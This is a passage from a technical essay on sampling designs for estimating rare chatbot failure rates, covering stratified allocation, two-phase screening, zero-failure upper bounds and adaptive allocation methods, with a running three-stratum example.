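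To get equal absolute errors, the evaluator would need the opposite split, with runs allocated in proportion to p_h(1−p_h). This would give 98% of the budget to hazardous requests and two runs to everyday requests. A request for "the same precision in every category" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of error should be equal.

### Compromise allocations

Survey offices often have to publish figures for a whole country and for each of its regions. In *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, Kalton (2009) writes that selecting enough members of a small group is fairly simple when the sampling list identifies them. The main issue is how far to oversample when the survey must also produce estimates for other groups and the total population.

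Bankier's power allocation, published in 1988, is one compromise. The evaluator minimizes the sum of the squared relative errors of all the categories, after multiplying each relative error by the category's importance raised to a power q between 0 and 1. If importance means the share of all failures, and failures are rare, the best allocation gives each stratum runs in proportion to

w_h^q p_h^(q − 1/2)

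Setting q to 1 gives Neyman allocation. Setting it to 0 treats all categories as equally important and allocates runs in proportion to 1/√p_h. At q = 1/2, the failure rates cancel out and the allocation is proportional to √w_h.

This square-root allocation requires no guesses about failure rates. In the running example, it estimates P as precisely as equal allocation does. It also does less harm if all categories fail at the same rate, raising the variance by only 15%, compared with about 150% for equal allocation. It does well here partly because the rarely used categories happen to fail most. If they failed least, giving them extra runs would make the estimate of P less precise.

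Regional surveys support using simple compromises. Molefe (2022) reports that making each area's sample size proportional to a well-chosen power of its population works particularly well. In Molefe's tests with data on Swiss cantons and districts of Botswana, several simple designs came close to the optimum and had better practical properties. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, discuss a method that minimizes a weighted sum of the errors for the areas and the country. Such allocations do better on this combined measure than proportional or equal allocation.

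These studies combine each area's own result with information from the other areas, and the theoretically optimal allocation sometimes gives the smallest areas no sample. An evaluator should not copy this approach for hazardous requests, because blending their failure rate of 5% with the overall rate of 0.0158% would hide the problem that the category was created to measure.

Another approach is to set a maximum relative error for each figure and find the smallest budget that meets all the limits. Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants a relative error of at most 10% for hazardous requests, 20% for sensitive advice and 25% for P. The first two limits require 1,900 hazardous-request runs and 24,975 sensitive-advice runs. Another 7,085 everyday runs bring P within its limit, for a total of 33,960. Meeting the limit for P alone would take about 24,600 runs, so adding the two category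 limits raises the budget by 38%.

### Two-phase screening

When judging outputs takes much more work than generating them, the evaluator can use two-phase sampling. In the first phase, a quick test divides a large random sample of outputs into those that look like failures and those that do not. In the second phase, an expert labels some outputs from each group. The weighted estimate is calculated as before, except that the weights come from the first phase.

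Medical researchers have long used this method. Kalton and Anderson describe a survey of neurological disorders in a rural US county that used a questionnaire to identify which residents a neurologist should examine. The Deming Institute summarizes a 1977 essay by the statistician W. Edwards Deming about a similar plan, in which interviewers do the screening and a psychiatrist makes the diagnosis. Deming warned that the screening test must be relatively cheap and miss few cases, but that false alarms matter less.

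As Kalton and Anderson report, Deming suggested that the expert examination should cost at least six times as much as the screening, and preferably 40 times or more. Cases should also be less than a quarter as common among people who pass the screening as in the whole population. When cases are rare, a screening test at this limit misses about a quarter of them.

Estimating the overall failure rate in the running example shows why missed cases are so harmful. Suppose generating and screening an output costs one-fortieth as much as an expert label, and the evaluator's budget would cover 10,000 expert labels. The relative error under the best plan then depends on how good the screening test is.

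| Failures the test misses | Harmless outputs it flags | Relative error of P |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10% | 1% | 39% |
| 30% | 1% | 56% |
| No screening | | 80% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold barely helps, but cutting missed failures tenfold reduces the relative error from 39% to 23%. With the test that misses 10% of failures and flags about 1% of outputs, the evaluator screens about 103,000 outputs and has the expert label all 1,040 flagged ones. Most of the remaining budget goes to labeling about 6,400 unflagged outputs. The unflagged group contains only a tenth of the failures but accounts for almost two thirds of the variance.

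The unflagged group has this effect because it is so large. Only about one unflagged output in 62,600 is a failure, so the expert will probably find none among the 6,400. Finding one would add 0.000155 to the estimate and roughly double it. False alarms waste some labels, but only within the small flagged group.

Measuring how many failures the test misses is equally difficult. *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* (1994) considers a disease that affects 1% of people. Checking 3.3 times as many people with positive results reduces the number of negative results to check by only about 15% and the total number of checks by 11%. Most of the expensive checks must still be done on people who tested negative.

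Screening is therefore not always worthwhile. McNamee (2004), in *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection*, argues that efficiency alone does not necessarily justify two-phase designs, but that they can be useful when researchers also want to find cases to treat or study further. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, compared two-phase sampling with giving everyone the expensive test. In their main comparisons, giving everyone the expensive test was better only when it cost just five times as much as the cheap one, the cheap test was wrong 20% of the time, and at least 10% of people had the disease.

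Bekmetjev and colleagues also studied whether repeating the cheap test could replace the expert. This often worked well for common diseases, but it can fail badly for rare ones. In one simulation with a true prevalence of 0.1%, the average estimate was 3.0%. The method also assumes that the test's errors are independent, but an automatic classifier may make the same mistake every time it classifies the same output.

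When a screening test misses very few cases, researchers commonly save money by checking only the people it flags. Kalton and Anderson explain that the bias is then small compared with the standard error. In the example where the test misses 10% of failures, labeling only flagged outputs gives an estimate that is 10% too low on average but has a standard error of only 14% of P. This is much closer to the truth than the unbiased estimate, which has a relative error of 39%. However, the evaluator has to trust that the test misses only 10%. If it really misses half of the failures, the estimate is half the true value, and the evaluator cannot detect this from the labels on flagged outputs.

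Some published health surveys have this weakness. *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings*, a systematic review, found that some studies assumed, without checking, that no child who passed the first screening had the disorder. Any missed case makes such an estimate too low. Other studies avoided this by examining a random sample of the children who had passed. Researchers planned to do the same in *A prevalence study of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Russia*, but logistical problems prevented it, so they took the accuracy of their questionnaire from earlier evidence. Their estimate was stable across a broad range of plausible accuracy values, but they could not check those values in Russia.

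Researchers who do examine both groups must still weight the results correctly, because an expert usually sees a much larger fraction of the flagged cases. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, explain that estimates ignoring this difference can be biased. They compare methods that reweight the examined cases with methods that fill in the missing diagnoses from a statistical model. They prefer the semiparametric efficient approach, which they find more robust than the alternatives and about as precise, and they apply it to depression among adolescents.

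## Allocation when no failures have been seen

If no run fails, the weighted estimate of P and its reported standard error are both zero under every allocation, but the system may still fail in future runs. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal discussion of this point. After a test with no failures, an evaluator can instead report an upper bound on P, and Neyman allocation is not the best way to make that bound low.

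### The rule of three

Suppose the evaluator draws n requests at random from real traffic and none of them fails. The probability of this clean result is (1 − P)^n, which falls as P rises. It equals 5% when

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher failure rate, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 requests. The probability that P is below 0.0003 is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator knew before the test.

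For other confidence levels, the bound is approximately ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted probability of error (0.05 at 95% confidence). At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends such a formula for small medical trials, where researchers may want a level other than 95%.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown, but medical authors were discussing it by 1975. The rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because its upper bound depends only on trial size.

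The rule also works for subgroups. Proportional allocation of 10,000 runs gives the hazardous category 10 runs. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the hazardous failure rate is 30%, or 26% by the exact formula. Neyman allocation gives the category 352 runs, and if none of those fail, the bound is 0.85%. An evaluator can therefore tighten the bound for one small category by oversampling it, but this weakens the bound on P.

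### The bound across strata

With strata, the probability of a clean result is the product of (1 − p_h)^(n_h) over all strata. Different combinations of stratum failure rates can give the same overall rate P = Σ w_h p_h but different probabilities of a clean result. If the evaluator assumes nothing about where failures lie, the bound has to cover the worst combination, so it is the largest P for which a clean result still has a probability of 5%.

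When the failure rates are small, this condition is approximately Σ n_h p_h = 3. Raising the failure rate in stratum h uses up this total of 3 in proportion to n_h, and increases P in proportion to w_h. The worst case therefore puts all the failures in the stratum with the largest ratio of weight to runs, and the bound is

3 × max(w_h/n_h)

The approximation is safe, because −ln(1 − p_h) is never less than p_h and the exact bound is therefore never higher than this formula.

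Suppose an improved version of the chatbot in the running example passes all 10,000 runs. The weights are unchanged, but the failure rates are now unknown.

| Allocation of 10,000 clean runs | Everyday runs | Hazardous runs | 95% bound on P | 95% bound on the hazardous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 10 | 0.00030 | 26% |
| Square root of weight | 7,326 | 244 | 0.00037 | 1.2% |
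| Half proportional, half Neyman | 6,797 | 181 | 0.00040 | 1.6% |
| Neyman, from the old failure rates | 4,595 | 352 | 0.00059 | 0.85% |
| Equal | 3,334 | 3,333 | 0.00081 | 0.09% |

Under Neyman allocation, the worst case is that everyday requests fail at a rate of 0.00065 and the other categories never fail. P would then be 0.00059, and 5% of tests would still show no failures. Lowering this upper bound on P to 0.0003 with the same shares would take almost 20,000 runs without a failure.

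These bounds use the runs from all strata together. Adding up separate bounds for each stratum would be needlessly cautious. Under proportional allocation, each of the three strata would contribute about 0.0003, for a total of about 0.0009.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which concerns the risk of AI agents, describes a similar bound from 2020 for systems with several components that have passed every test. The system fails if all the components in certain groups fail together. The bound on its failure probability is ln(1/δ) divided by the total number of tests on the least-tested such group. It does not assume that components fail independently.

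### Why proportional allocation gives the lowest bound

The average of the ratios w_h/n_h, weighted by each stratum's share of the runs, is Σ (n_h/n)(w_h/n_h) = 1/n. The largest ratio is at least this average, and equals it only if all the ratios are the same. The bound is therefore at least 3/n, and it equals 3/n only under proportional allocation.

The result also holds without the approximation for small failure rates. If all strata fail at the same rate r, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − r)^n, however the evaluator divides the runs. The evaluator cannot rule out this case in advance, so no allocation can give a bound below 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

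Proportional allocation reaches this minimum because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. With n_h = n w_h, this gives

Π (1 − p_h)^(n w_h) ≤ (Σ w_h (1 − p_h))^n = (1 − P)^n

If the left side is at least 5%, the right side must be too, so P is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Proportional allocation therefore gives the same bound as plain random sampling, and oversampling any stratum raises the bound.

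An evaluator can leave out a very small stratum and still report a valid bound. Since a failure rate cannot exceed 1, a stratum cannot add more than its weight to P. To show that P is below 0.01, the evaluator could skip hazardous requests, assume that all of them fail, and add their weight of 0.001 to the bound for the rest. This takes 332 clean runs instead of 299. Skipping hazardous requests never saves runs, but it may save money if those runs are expensive. Skipping them cannot work for a target of 0.0003, which is less than the stratum's weight.

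### Proportional sampling in software testing

Software engineers have studied the same allocation problem in a long debate about whether to sort a program's inputs into categories before testing, which they call partition testing, or to draw inputs at random. Early studies compared the two methods by their probability of catching at least one failure. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) notes that these studies indicated partition testing was not significantly more effective.

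In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) ran simulations that typically used 25 categories of random size. A few categories almost always failed and the others rarely did. Across all the failure rates, numbers of categories and numbers of tests per category they tried, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to catch a failure.

A simple case shows why the difference is so small. Suppose there are K categories of equal size, the tester runs one test in each, and all failures lie in one category. Partition testing then catches a failure with probability KP, while K random tests do so with probability 1 − (1 − P)^K. With 50 categories and a failure rate of 0.001, random testing is 98% as effective as partition testing. The difference becomes large only when K is close to 1/P, where random testing is still 63% as effective. For the original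 failure rates in the running example, that would take about 6,300 categories.

Partition testing did somewhat better when Hamlet and Taylor gave the rarely used categories higher failure rates. In one such case, random testing was 77% as effective as partition testing. They concluded that partitioning helps only by putting more tests where failures are likely.

They objected mainly to treating a partition test without a failure as evidence of reliability. For 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million failure-free runs on typical inputs. One failure-free test in each of 100 categories supports only a bound of about 1 in 25, however carefully the tester chose the categories. Tests designed to expose particular faults also lose their significance once developers fix those faults. For the same reason, a chatbot retrained on a set of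 hazardous prompts may pass them all and still fail on others.

T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu proved in 1994 that proportional sampling is at least as likely as random testing to catch a failure. In 2000 they proved that no other allocation has this property for every program. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) brings these results together.

The first result follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that proportional sampling is never more likely than random testing to find no failures. The second holds because any split that is not proportional gives some stratum h fewer than n w_h runs. If all the failures lie in that stratum and are rare, the split catches one with probability about n_h p_h, while random testing does so with a higher probability, about n w_h p_h.

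The theorem has several conditions:

- The categories do not overlap.
- The tester draws inputs independently and can draw the same input twice.
- Both methods use the same total number of tests.
- The proportional shares are whole numbers.

Chen and Yu also measure a category's size by the number of possible inputs it contains, rather than by how often people use them. Chen and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that usage is often unknown and can change. The proof also holds when size is measured by share of real traffic, which a bound on P requires.

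If the shares are not whole numbers, Chen and Yu's algorithm gives every category one test, then gives each further test to the category with the lowest sampling rate so far. With 500 runs in the running example, the share for hazardous requests would be half a run, and they would receive one.

*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs when the tester does not know the correct answers. For example, a tester can check whether a program's value for sin(−x) is the negative of its value for sin(x). An input can be part of many checks, so Zhou and colleagues give it a probability of revealing a fault instead of labeling it as failing or not. They prove the theorem for two categories, then add more one at a time, treating all the earlier ones as a single category. Experiments on eight programs with 184 deliberately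 altered versions agreed with the theory. Because the proof allows an input to fail only some of the time, the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that answers the same request differently on each run.

In practice, proportional sampling usually improves only slightly on random testing. With the original failure rates in the running example, 10,000 proportional runs have a 79.7% chance of catching at least one failure, compared with 79.4% for random runs. With Neyman allocation, the chance is above 99.99%. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with faults planted in published programs. The experiment divided the inputs into as many equal categories as there were tests, and the average improvement over random testing was about 7.5%.

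Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling forces a stronger method to imitate a weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that they never called it the best method. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and consider it unsuitable for testers willing to accept more risk for better results.

### Prior knowledge as a reason to oversample

Evaluators usually know something about where failures are likely. Hamlet and Taylor recommend extra tests for code that has failed before, that developers changed late, or that the least experienced programmer wrote. Such knowledge can affect the bound only if the evaluator states it as an assumption about the failure rates, such as a ranking of the strata, a cap on a failure rate, or a prior distribution.

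Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, prove that moving tests from a safer category to a riskier one never lowers the chance of catching at least one failure. Testers therefore need only a ranking of the categories by risk to decide which to oversample, and they can base it on past failures, code complexity, or expert judgment.

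Suppose the evaluator knows that everyday requests fail no more often than sensitive ones, and sensitive ones no more often than hazardous ones. Neyman allocation is then at least as likely as proportional allocation to find a failure, so its bound falls from 0.00059 to 0.0003. The bound cannot fall further, because the three strata could still have equal failure rates.

With this ranking, the evaluator could spend all 10,000 runs on hazardous requests and still report a bound of 0.0003, but the bound would then depend entirely on the ranking. A chatbot trained to refuse anything that looks hazardous could pass all these runs and still fail on everyday requests. Chan and colleagues advise against testing only the riskiest category because this would miss faults in the others.

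A known cap on one stratum's failure rate can lower the bound on P below 3/n. Suppose a large audit shows that everyday requests fail at a rate of at most 0.0001, so they add at most 0.00009 to P. If the evaluator divides all 10,000 runs proportionally between the other two strata and sees no failures, the bound on their contribution is 0.00003. The bound on P is then 0.00012, less than half the 0.0003 from proportional allocation across all three strata.

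This works only if the cap is below about 3/n, here 0.0003. If it is higher, all strata could still fail at a rate of 3/n, and proportional allocation remains best. The cap also needs good evidence, and proving a cap of 0.0001 by testing alone would take about 30,000 everyday runs without a failure. If the audit has a 5% chance of error, the combined bound has up to a 10% chance of error. Ji and Wang in effect used a cap of zero when they assumed that their lowest stratum never exceeded the lift threshold.

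The evaluator can instead use a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution for each failure rate before the test. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian zero-failure reliability demonstration*, uses beta distributions with parameters α_h and β_h, which act like α_h failures and β_h successes from imaginary earlier tests. After n_h clean runs, the expected failure rate in stratum h is α_h/(α_h + β_h + n_h). To minimize the expected number of failures in later use, the evaluator should make n_h + α_h + β_h proportional to

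√(w_h α_h)

The allocation therefore depends on the prior. If the imaginary tests are few and α_h is the same in every stratum, the number of runs in each stratum is nearly proportional to the square root of its weight. If α_h is proportional to the weight, the number of runs is also nearly proportional to the weight. If α_h is proportional to the weight times the suspected failure rate, the result is approximately Neyman allocation.

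Rahrouh warns that the required number of tests is very sensitive to α. In one example, a system has to complete a series of tasks, ten on average, without failure. To reach a 95% probability of success, it must first pass 190 tests if α is 1, 383 if α is 2, and 16 if α is 0.1. Splitting a category into several and using the same α for each also adds imaginary failures, which raises the number of tests. In Rahrouh's model, the categories are independent, so passing tests in one category provides no evidence about another.

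Testers can also be wrong about where the failures are. Frankl and others (1998, cited by Chen and colleagues) recommend targeted testing when the tester has good intuition about likely failures, and suggest that testing on typical use may be better otherwise. They also warn against relying on testers' opinions of their own judgment without measuring how well their choices work.

Oversampling can also make sense when some failures do more harm than others, even if the evaluator knows nothing about the failure rates. *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing* (Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, 1993) studies upper bounds on the expected harm from failures. When a test finds no failures, the best allocation is proportional to each stratum's weight times the harm of a failure there. If a hazardous failure is 50 times as harmful as any other, hazardous requests should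 get about 477 of the 10,000 runs instead of 10. The bound on expected harm, measured in ordinary failures per request, then falls from 0.013 to 0.00031.

### Bounds after a few failures

Under proportional allocation, the total number of rare failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean nP, regardless of how the failures are spread among the strata. The 95% upper bound on P is about 4.74/n after one failure, 6.30/n after two and 7.75/n after three. With 10,000 runs, a single failure raises the bound from 0.0003 to 0.00047.

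Under other allocations, the total number of failures is not enough to calculate a bound, because a failure counts for more in some strata than in others. The evaluator has to decide which results count as stronger evidence of a high P, then search for the worst combination of stratum failure rates. *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019) constructs an exact interval for two strata, meaning that its probability of error never exceeds the stated level for any pair of failure rates.

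## Learning the allocation while sampling

An evaluator who does not know the failure rates can estimate them from early runs and use the estimates to allocate later runs across categories. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, the early runs often contain none. An evaluator who then treats the failure rate as zero can end up with a worse allocation than one who ignored the early results.

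### A pilot followed by a fixed split

The simplest plan has two stages. The evaluator first does a pilot with the same number of runs in every stratum and calculates each stratum's observed standard deviation, σ̂_h = √(p̂_h(1−p̂_h)), where p̂_h is the observed failure rate. The evaluator then uses Neyman's rule to divide the remaining budget, with σ̂_h in place of σ_h. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (Yu, Zhai and Sra, 2019) calls this plan explore-then-commit and applies it to measuring a classifier's accuracy with few labels.

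A pilot that is too large adds little error. Later runs can make up for a shortage in any stratum, so the evaluator wastes only the runs that exceed a stratum's Neyman share. In the running example, Neyman allocation gives hazardous requests 352 of the 10,000 runs. A pilot of 200 runs per stratum wastes no runs, and a pilot of 1,000 per stratum raises the relative error only from 39% to 40%.

A pilot that is too small can make the estimate far too low. Sensitive advice fails at a rate of 0.001, so 200 runs produce no failures with probability 0.999^200, or 82%. The observed standard deviation is then zero, and Neyman's rule allocates no more runs to that stratum. Everyday requests almost certainly show no failures either. Hazardous requests produce about ten failures in the pilot and therefore get all 9,400 remaining runs. The final estimate is about 0.00005, less than a third of P, yet the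 usual formula gives it a relative error of only 4%. The evaluator can't tell from these two figures that two strata received no runs after the pilot.

Pettersson and Krumscheid (2021), in *Adaptive stratified sampling for non-smooth problems*, study this problem in engineering simulations. They bound the probability of a zero variance estimate using the kurtosis, which is high when most of a variable's variance comes from rare extreme values. For a failure rate of 0.001, the kurtosis is about 998 and the bound for 200 runs is 83%, close to the exact 82%. But the kurtosis can't be estimated from a pilot without failures. They suggest assuming a standard value, such as 3 for a normal distribution, but in this example that would give a bound of 1%, which is far too low.

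A pilot needs about 3/p_h runs in stratum h to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is 3,000 runs for sensitive advice and 300,000 for everyday requests, the latter being 30 times the whole budget.

### Re-estimating in rounds

An evaluator can also keep revising the split. Jourdain and Etoré (2014), in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods*, think it a pity to use the pilot runs only for planning. Their algorithm works in rounds and uses every run both to estimate the average and to improve the allocation:

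1. In the first round, set every standard deviation to 1, which gives nearly proportional allocation.
2. At the start of each later round, recalculate the standard deviations from all runs so far.
3. Give every stratum one run, then divide the rest of the round according to the new estimates.

They propose two ways to carry out the last step. The evaluator can allocate the new runs in proportion to w_h σ̂_h, or can choose them to minimize the estimated variance of the result from all runs, old and new. In the second version, a stratum that already has more than its share gets only its one reserved run. If every estimated standard deviation is zero, both versions return to proportional allocation.

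Jourdain and Etoré prove that √n(P̂ − P) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance (Σ w_h σ_h)². In the limit, the evaluator therefore does as well as someone who knew the failure rates from the start. This works because the reserved runs make the number of runs in every stratum grow without bound, so all the estimates converge. The theorem also requires the number of rounds to become negligible compared with n. Otherwise the reserved runs would take up a fixed fraction of the budget.

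Reaching the limit can take a very large number of rounds. Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses ten rounds of 1,000 runs. The first round has 898 everyday requests, 100 requests for sensitive advice and 2 hazardous requests, with an 81% chance that none of them fails. If the first failure comes from sensitive advice, that stratum gets 998 of the next 1,000 runs, and the other two get one each. At one run per round, everyday requests would take 100,000 rounds on average to produce a failure.

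Hait replaces the reserved runs with random exploration. At step t, the evaluator follows the estimated split with probability 1 − ε_t and otherwise picks a stratum from a fixed distribution that includes all of them. The allocation converges if the ε_t shrink to zero but their sum is infinite. Setting ε_t = 1/t meets both conditions but gives only about ten exploratory runs in the first 10,000.

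### Upper confidence bounds

Another approach is to treat a stratum as more variable than it looks until it has had enough runs. Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, analyze an algorithm of this kind called MC-UCB, short for Monte Carlo upper confidence bound. It starts with two runs in each stratum and gives every further run to the stratum with the largest value of

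(w_h/n_h)(σ̂_h + A/√n_h)

where n_h is the number of runs the stratum has so far. Without the term A/√n_h, the algorithm would keep w_h σ̂_h/n_h equal across strata, which is Neyman's rule. The extra term is a bonus for uncertainty. A stratum without failures still has a positive value, so it keeps receiving runs.

The constant A controls how cautious the algorithm is. The proof uses

A = 2√((1 + 3b + 4f²) log(2nK/δ))

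where K is the number of strata, δ is a small error probability, f is an upper limit on the failure rates and their standard deviations, and b describes how heavy the tails of the noise are. If the evaluator knows only that a rate cannot exceed 1, then f = 1. Even with b = 0, A is about 16.7 for 10,000 runs, three strata and δ = 0.05.

This is very large for a pass-or-fail outcome, whose standard deviation is at most 0.5. The bonus exceeds 0.5 until a stratum has about 1,100 runs. In sensitive advice, it exceeds the true standard deviation of 0.0316 until the stratum has about 280,000 runs. With a budget of 10,000, the observed failures therefore hardly affect the allocation. The algorithm roughly equalizes w_h A/n_h^(3/2) across strata, which makes the number of runs in each nearly proportional to w_h^(2/3).

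Users can choose a smaller A. In an experiment on pricing a financial option, Carpentier and Munos set A based on the range of the payoffs. A smaller A reduces the bonus, which lets the estimates influence the split sooner but gives less protection to a stratum whose first runs all pass.

### The remedies compared

The following table starts from the most likely pilot result in the running example, with 200 runs in each stratum and 0, 0 and 10 failures. Each rule then determines the final split of all 10,000 runs. The last column gives the relative error P would have if the evaluator had fixed that split beforehand.

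| Rule after the pilot | Everyday | Sensitive | Hazardous | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Neyman, no protection | 200 | 200 | 9,600 | 189% |
| Half proportional, half estimated Neyman | 4,500 | 495 | 5,005 | 93% |
| At least 10% of the budget per stratum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 85% |
| Smoothed rates, same prior for all strata | 8,829 | 971 | 200 | 67% |
| At least 20% of the budget per stratum | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
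| MC-UCB with A = 16.7 | 7,890 | 1,910 | 200 | 51% |
| Smoothed rates, prior from an earlier version | 4,980 | 4,638 | 382 | 39% |

For comparison, the relative error is 79% under proportional allocation and 46% under equal allocation, neither of which needs a pilot.

Mixing with proportional allocation limits how much wrong estimates can raise the variance, but it wastes half the budget here because the half allocated by the estimated shares goes entirely to hazardous requests. Pettersson and Krumscheid show that when a fraction α of the runs follows the true Neyman shares, the variance is at most V_prop/(1−α) and at most V_Neyman/α, where V_prop and V_Neyman are the variances under purely proportional and purely Neyman allocation. If the estimated shares are wrong, only the first limit holds. They also propose starting with α = 0 and raising it as the estimates become more reliable, which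 would avoid the worst of the waste in this example.

A minimum share is easy to explain and works well if it is large, but a minimum of 10% still leaves 80% of the budget in a stratum that should get 3.5%.

Smoothing uses a beta prior. In the fourth row, the prior adds half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary success to every stratum. Everyday requests and sensitive advice then have the same estimated failure rate, 0.0025, so the rule divides runs between them in proportion to their weights. The last row instead bases the prior on failure rates from an earlier version of the chatbot, adding half a failure in 50,000 imaginary runs for everyday requests, 500 for sensitive advice and 10 for hazardous requests. The result is almost as good as Neyman allocation with known rates, but only because the earlier rates are still correct.

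MC-UCB learns little in this example, but it does well without prior knowledge because it allocates samples in proportion to w_h^(2/3). This allocation lies between proportional and equal allocation, and equal allocation happens to work well here.

The published experiments mostly test problems easier than estimating rare failure probabilities. Yu and colleagues simulated ten strata in which the classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. An algorithm with upper confidence bounds came closest to the ideal. Explore-then-commit started well but later fell behind, and the unprotected rule did worst because it put too many samples into one stratum early on. The pattern was similar when they measured an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, with images grouped by the classifier's confidence. Every simulated stratum has a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.5, which can be estimated from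 a few dozen labels. The standard deviation is much harder to estimate in a stratum with one failure in a thousand.

### The cost of not knowing the rates

Theorists measure an adaptive method by its excess variance, the amount by which Σ w_h² σ_h²/n_h exceeds the minimum (Σ w_h σ_h)²/n. Carpentier and Munos prove that the expected excess of MC-UCB is at most of order K^(1/3) n^(−4/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can beat this order on every problem with K equally weighted strata. Yu and colleagues prove a much smaller upper bound, of order K log n/n², both for explore-then-commit and for their own algorithm, which uses upper confidence bounds.

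The minimum variance falls as 1/n, so the excess variance, as a fraction of that minimum, falls as (K/n)^(1/3) in the first result and as K log(n)/n in the second. With ten strata and 10,000 runs, these fractions are 10% and 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The two results rest on different assumptions, so the second does not contradict the lower bound in the first. Yu and colleagues assume that every stratum's standard deviation stays above some fixed positive number. Carpentier and Munos prove their lower bound without this condition, using strata in which failures become rarer as the budget grows.

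In that proof, half of the strata fail with probability 1/2. Each of the others has a failure rate of either μ/2 or 3μ/2, and the method must distinguish the two. In the hardest case, the standard deviation in these strata is about (K/n)^(1/3), which makes μ about (K/n)^(2/3). With K = 10 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.1 and μ is 0.01. Neyman allocation then gives each of these strata fewer than 200 runs, which produce about two failures. That is too few to tell a rate of 0.005 from one of 0.015, so any method will misclassify many of these strata.

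A short calculation shows how the faster rate depends on the failure rates. When failures are rare, σ̂_h is close to √p̂_h, and its relative error is half that of p̂_h, or 1/(2√(n_h p_h)). If the evaluator could base the split on estimates this good, the excess would be, relative to the minimum variance, about

(1/4n) Σ (1 − a*_h)/p_h

where a*_h is the Neyman share. For fixed failure rates this falls as 1/n, in line with Yu and colleagues. But each term is divided by p_h, so it grows without limit as failures become rarer. If p_h shrinks with the budget as in the hard case above, the formula gives an excess of order K^(1/3) n^(−4/3).

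In the running example with 10,000 runs, hazardous requests contribute 0.05% to the relative excess, sensitive advice 1.2% and everyday requests 135%. The approximation needs at least a few failures in each stratum, and 4,595 everyday runs produce 0.05 on average, so the 135% is not a usable prediction. It does show that the evaluator cannot learn the failure rate for everyday requests. Yu and colleagues write that their main results still hold without the assumption about standard deviations, but given the lower bound, they cannot hold with one constant for all problems.

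The guarantee for MC-UCB covers rare failures, but its constants are large. For the running example, again with f = 1 and b = 0, it limits the excess to about 2,800 times the minimum variance. Lowering that limit to the minimum variance would take a budget of about 10^15 runs. These theorems show how the difficulty grows with the number of strata and the rarity of failures, but an evaluator cannot use them to judge whether 10,000 runs are likely to give a good result.

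### The number of strata

Finer strata never make the estimate worse when the failure rates are known, but otherwise each new stratum adds another rate to learn. With 50 strata, a pilot of 200 runs per stratum would use up a budget of 10,000 runs.

Carpentier and Munos showed the trade-off in their option-pricing experiment. As they increased the number of strata, the error of MC-UCB first fell and then rose. The best number of strata was larger with 2,000 runs than with 200. At every number of strata they tried, MC-UCB did at least as well as spreading the runs evenly across them.

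They also derive the best order of magnitude for the number of strata when the strata divide up numerical inputs and the outcome varies smoothly with those inputs. With one input and a function whose slope is bounded, the number of strata should grow as n^(1/4), where n is the number of runs. For 10,000 runs, n^(1/4) is 10. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so an evaluator can conclude only that the number of strata should grow much more slowly than the budget.

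The sizes of the strata matter as well as their number. *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration* (Carpentier and Munos, 2013) refines the limit on the excess by replacing K^(1/3) with Σ w_h^(2/3). The two are equal when all strata have the same weight. If the weights shrink quickly from one stratum to the next, the sum stays below a constant however many strata there are.

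In the running example the sum is 1.16. Dividing hazardous requests into ten equal subcategories raises it by only 1%, while dividing everyday requests into ten nearly doubles it. An evaluator can therefore divide rare kinds of request finely, because mistakes in splitting them have little effect on P. The same paper describes an algorithm that chooses the strata during sampling by repeatedly halving the input space. Its variance bound is within a constant factor of the best bound for MC-UCB on any set of strata that such halving can produce.

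Pettersson and Krumscheid also split strata during sampling, each time choosing the split that appears to reduce the variance most. On engineering problems with abrupt jumps in the output, they report speedups of up to 1,000 times over plain random sampling. But if a stratum's samples all fall on one side of a jump, they provide no evidence for splitting it. A category would likewise remain undivided if its failures came from one small, untested kind of request.

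### Bias from adaptive sampling
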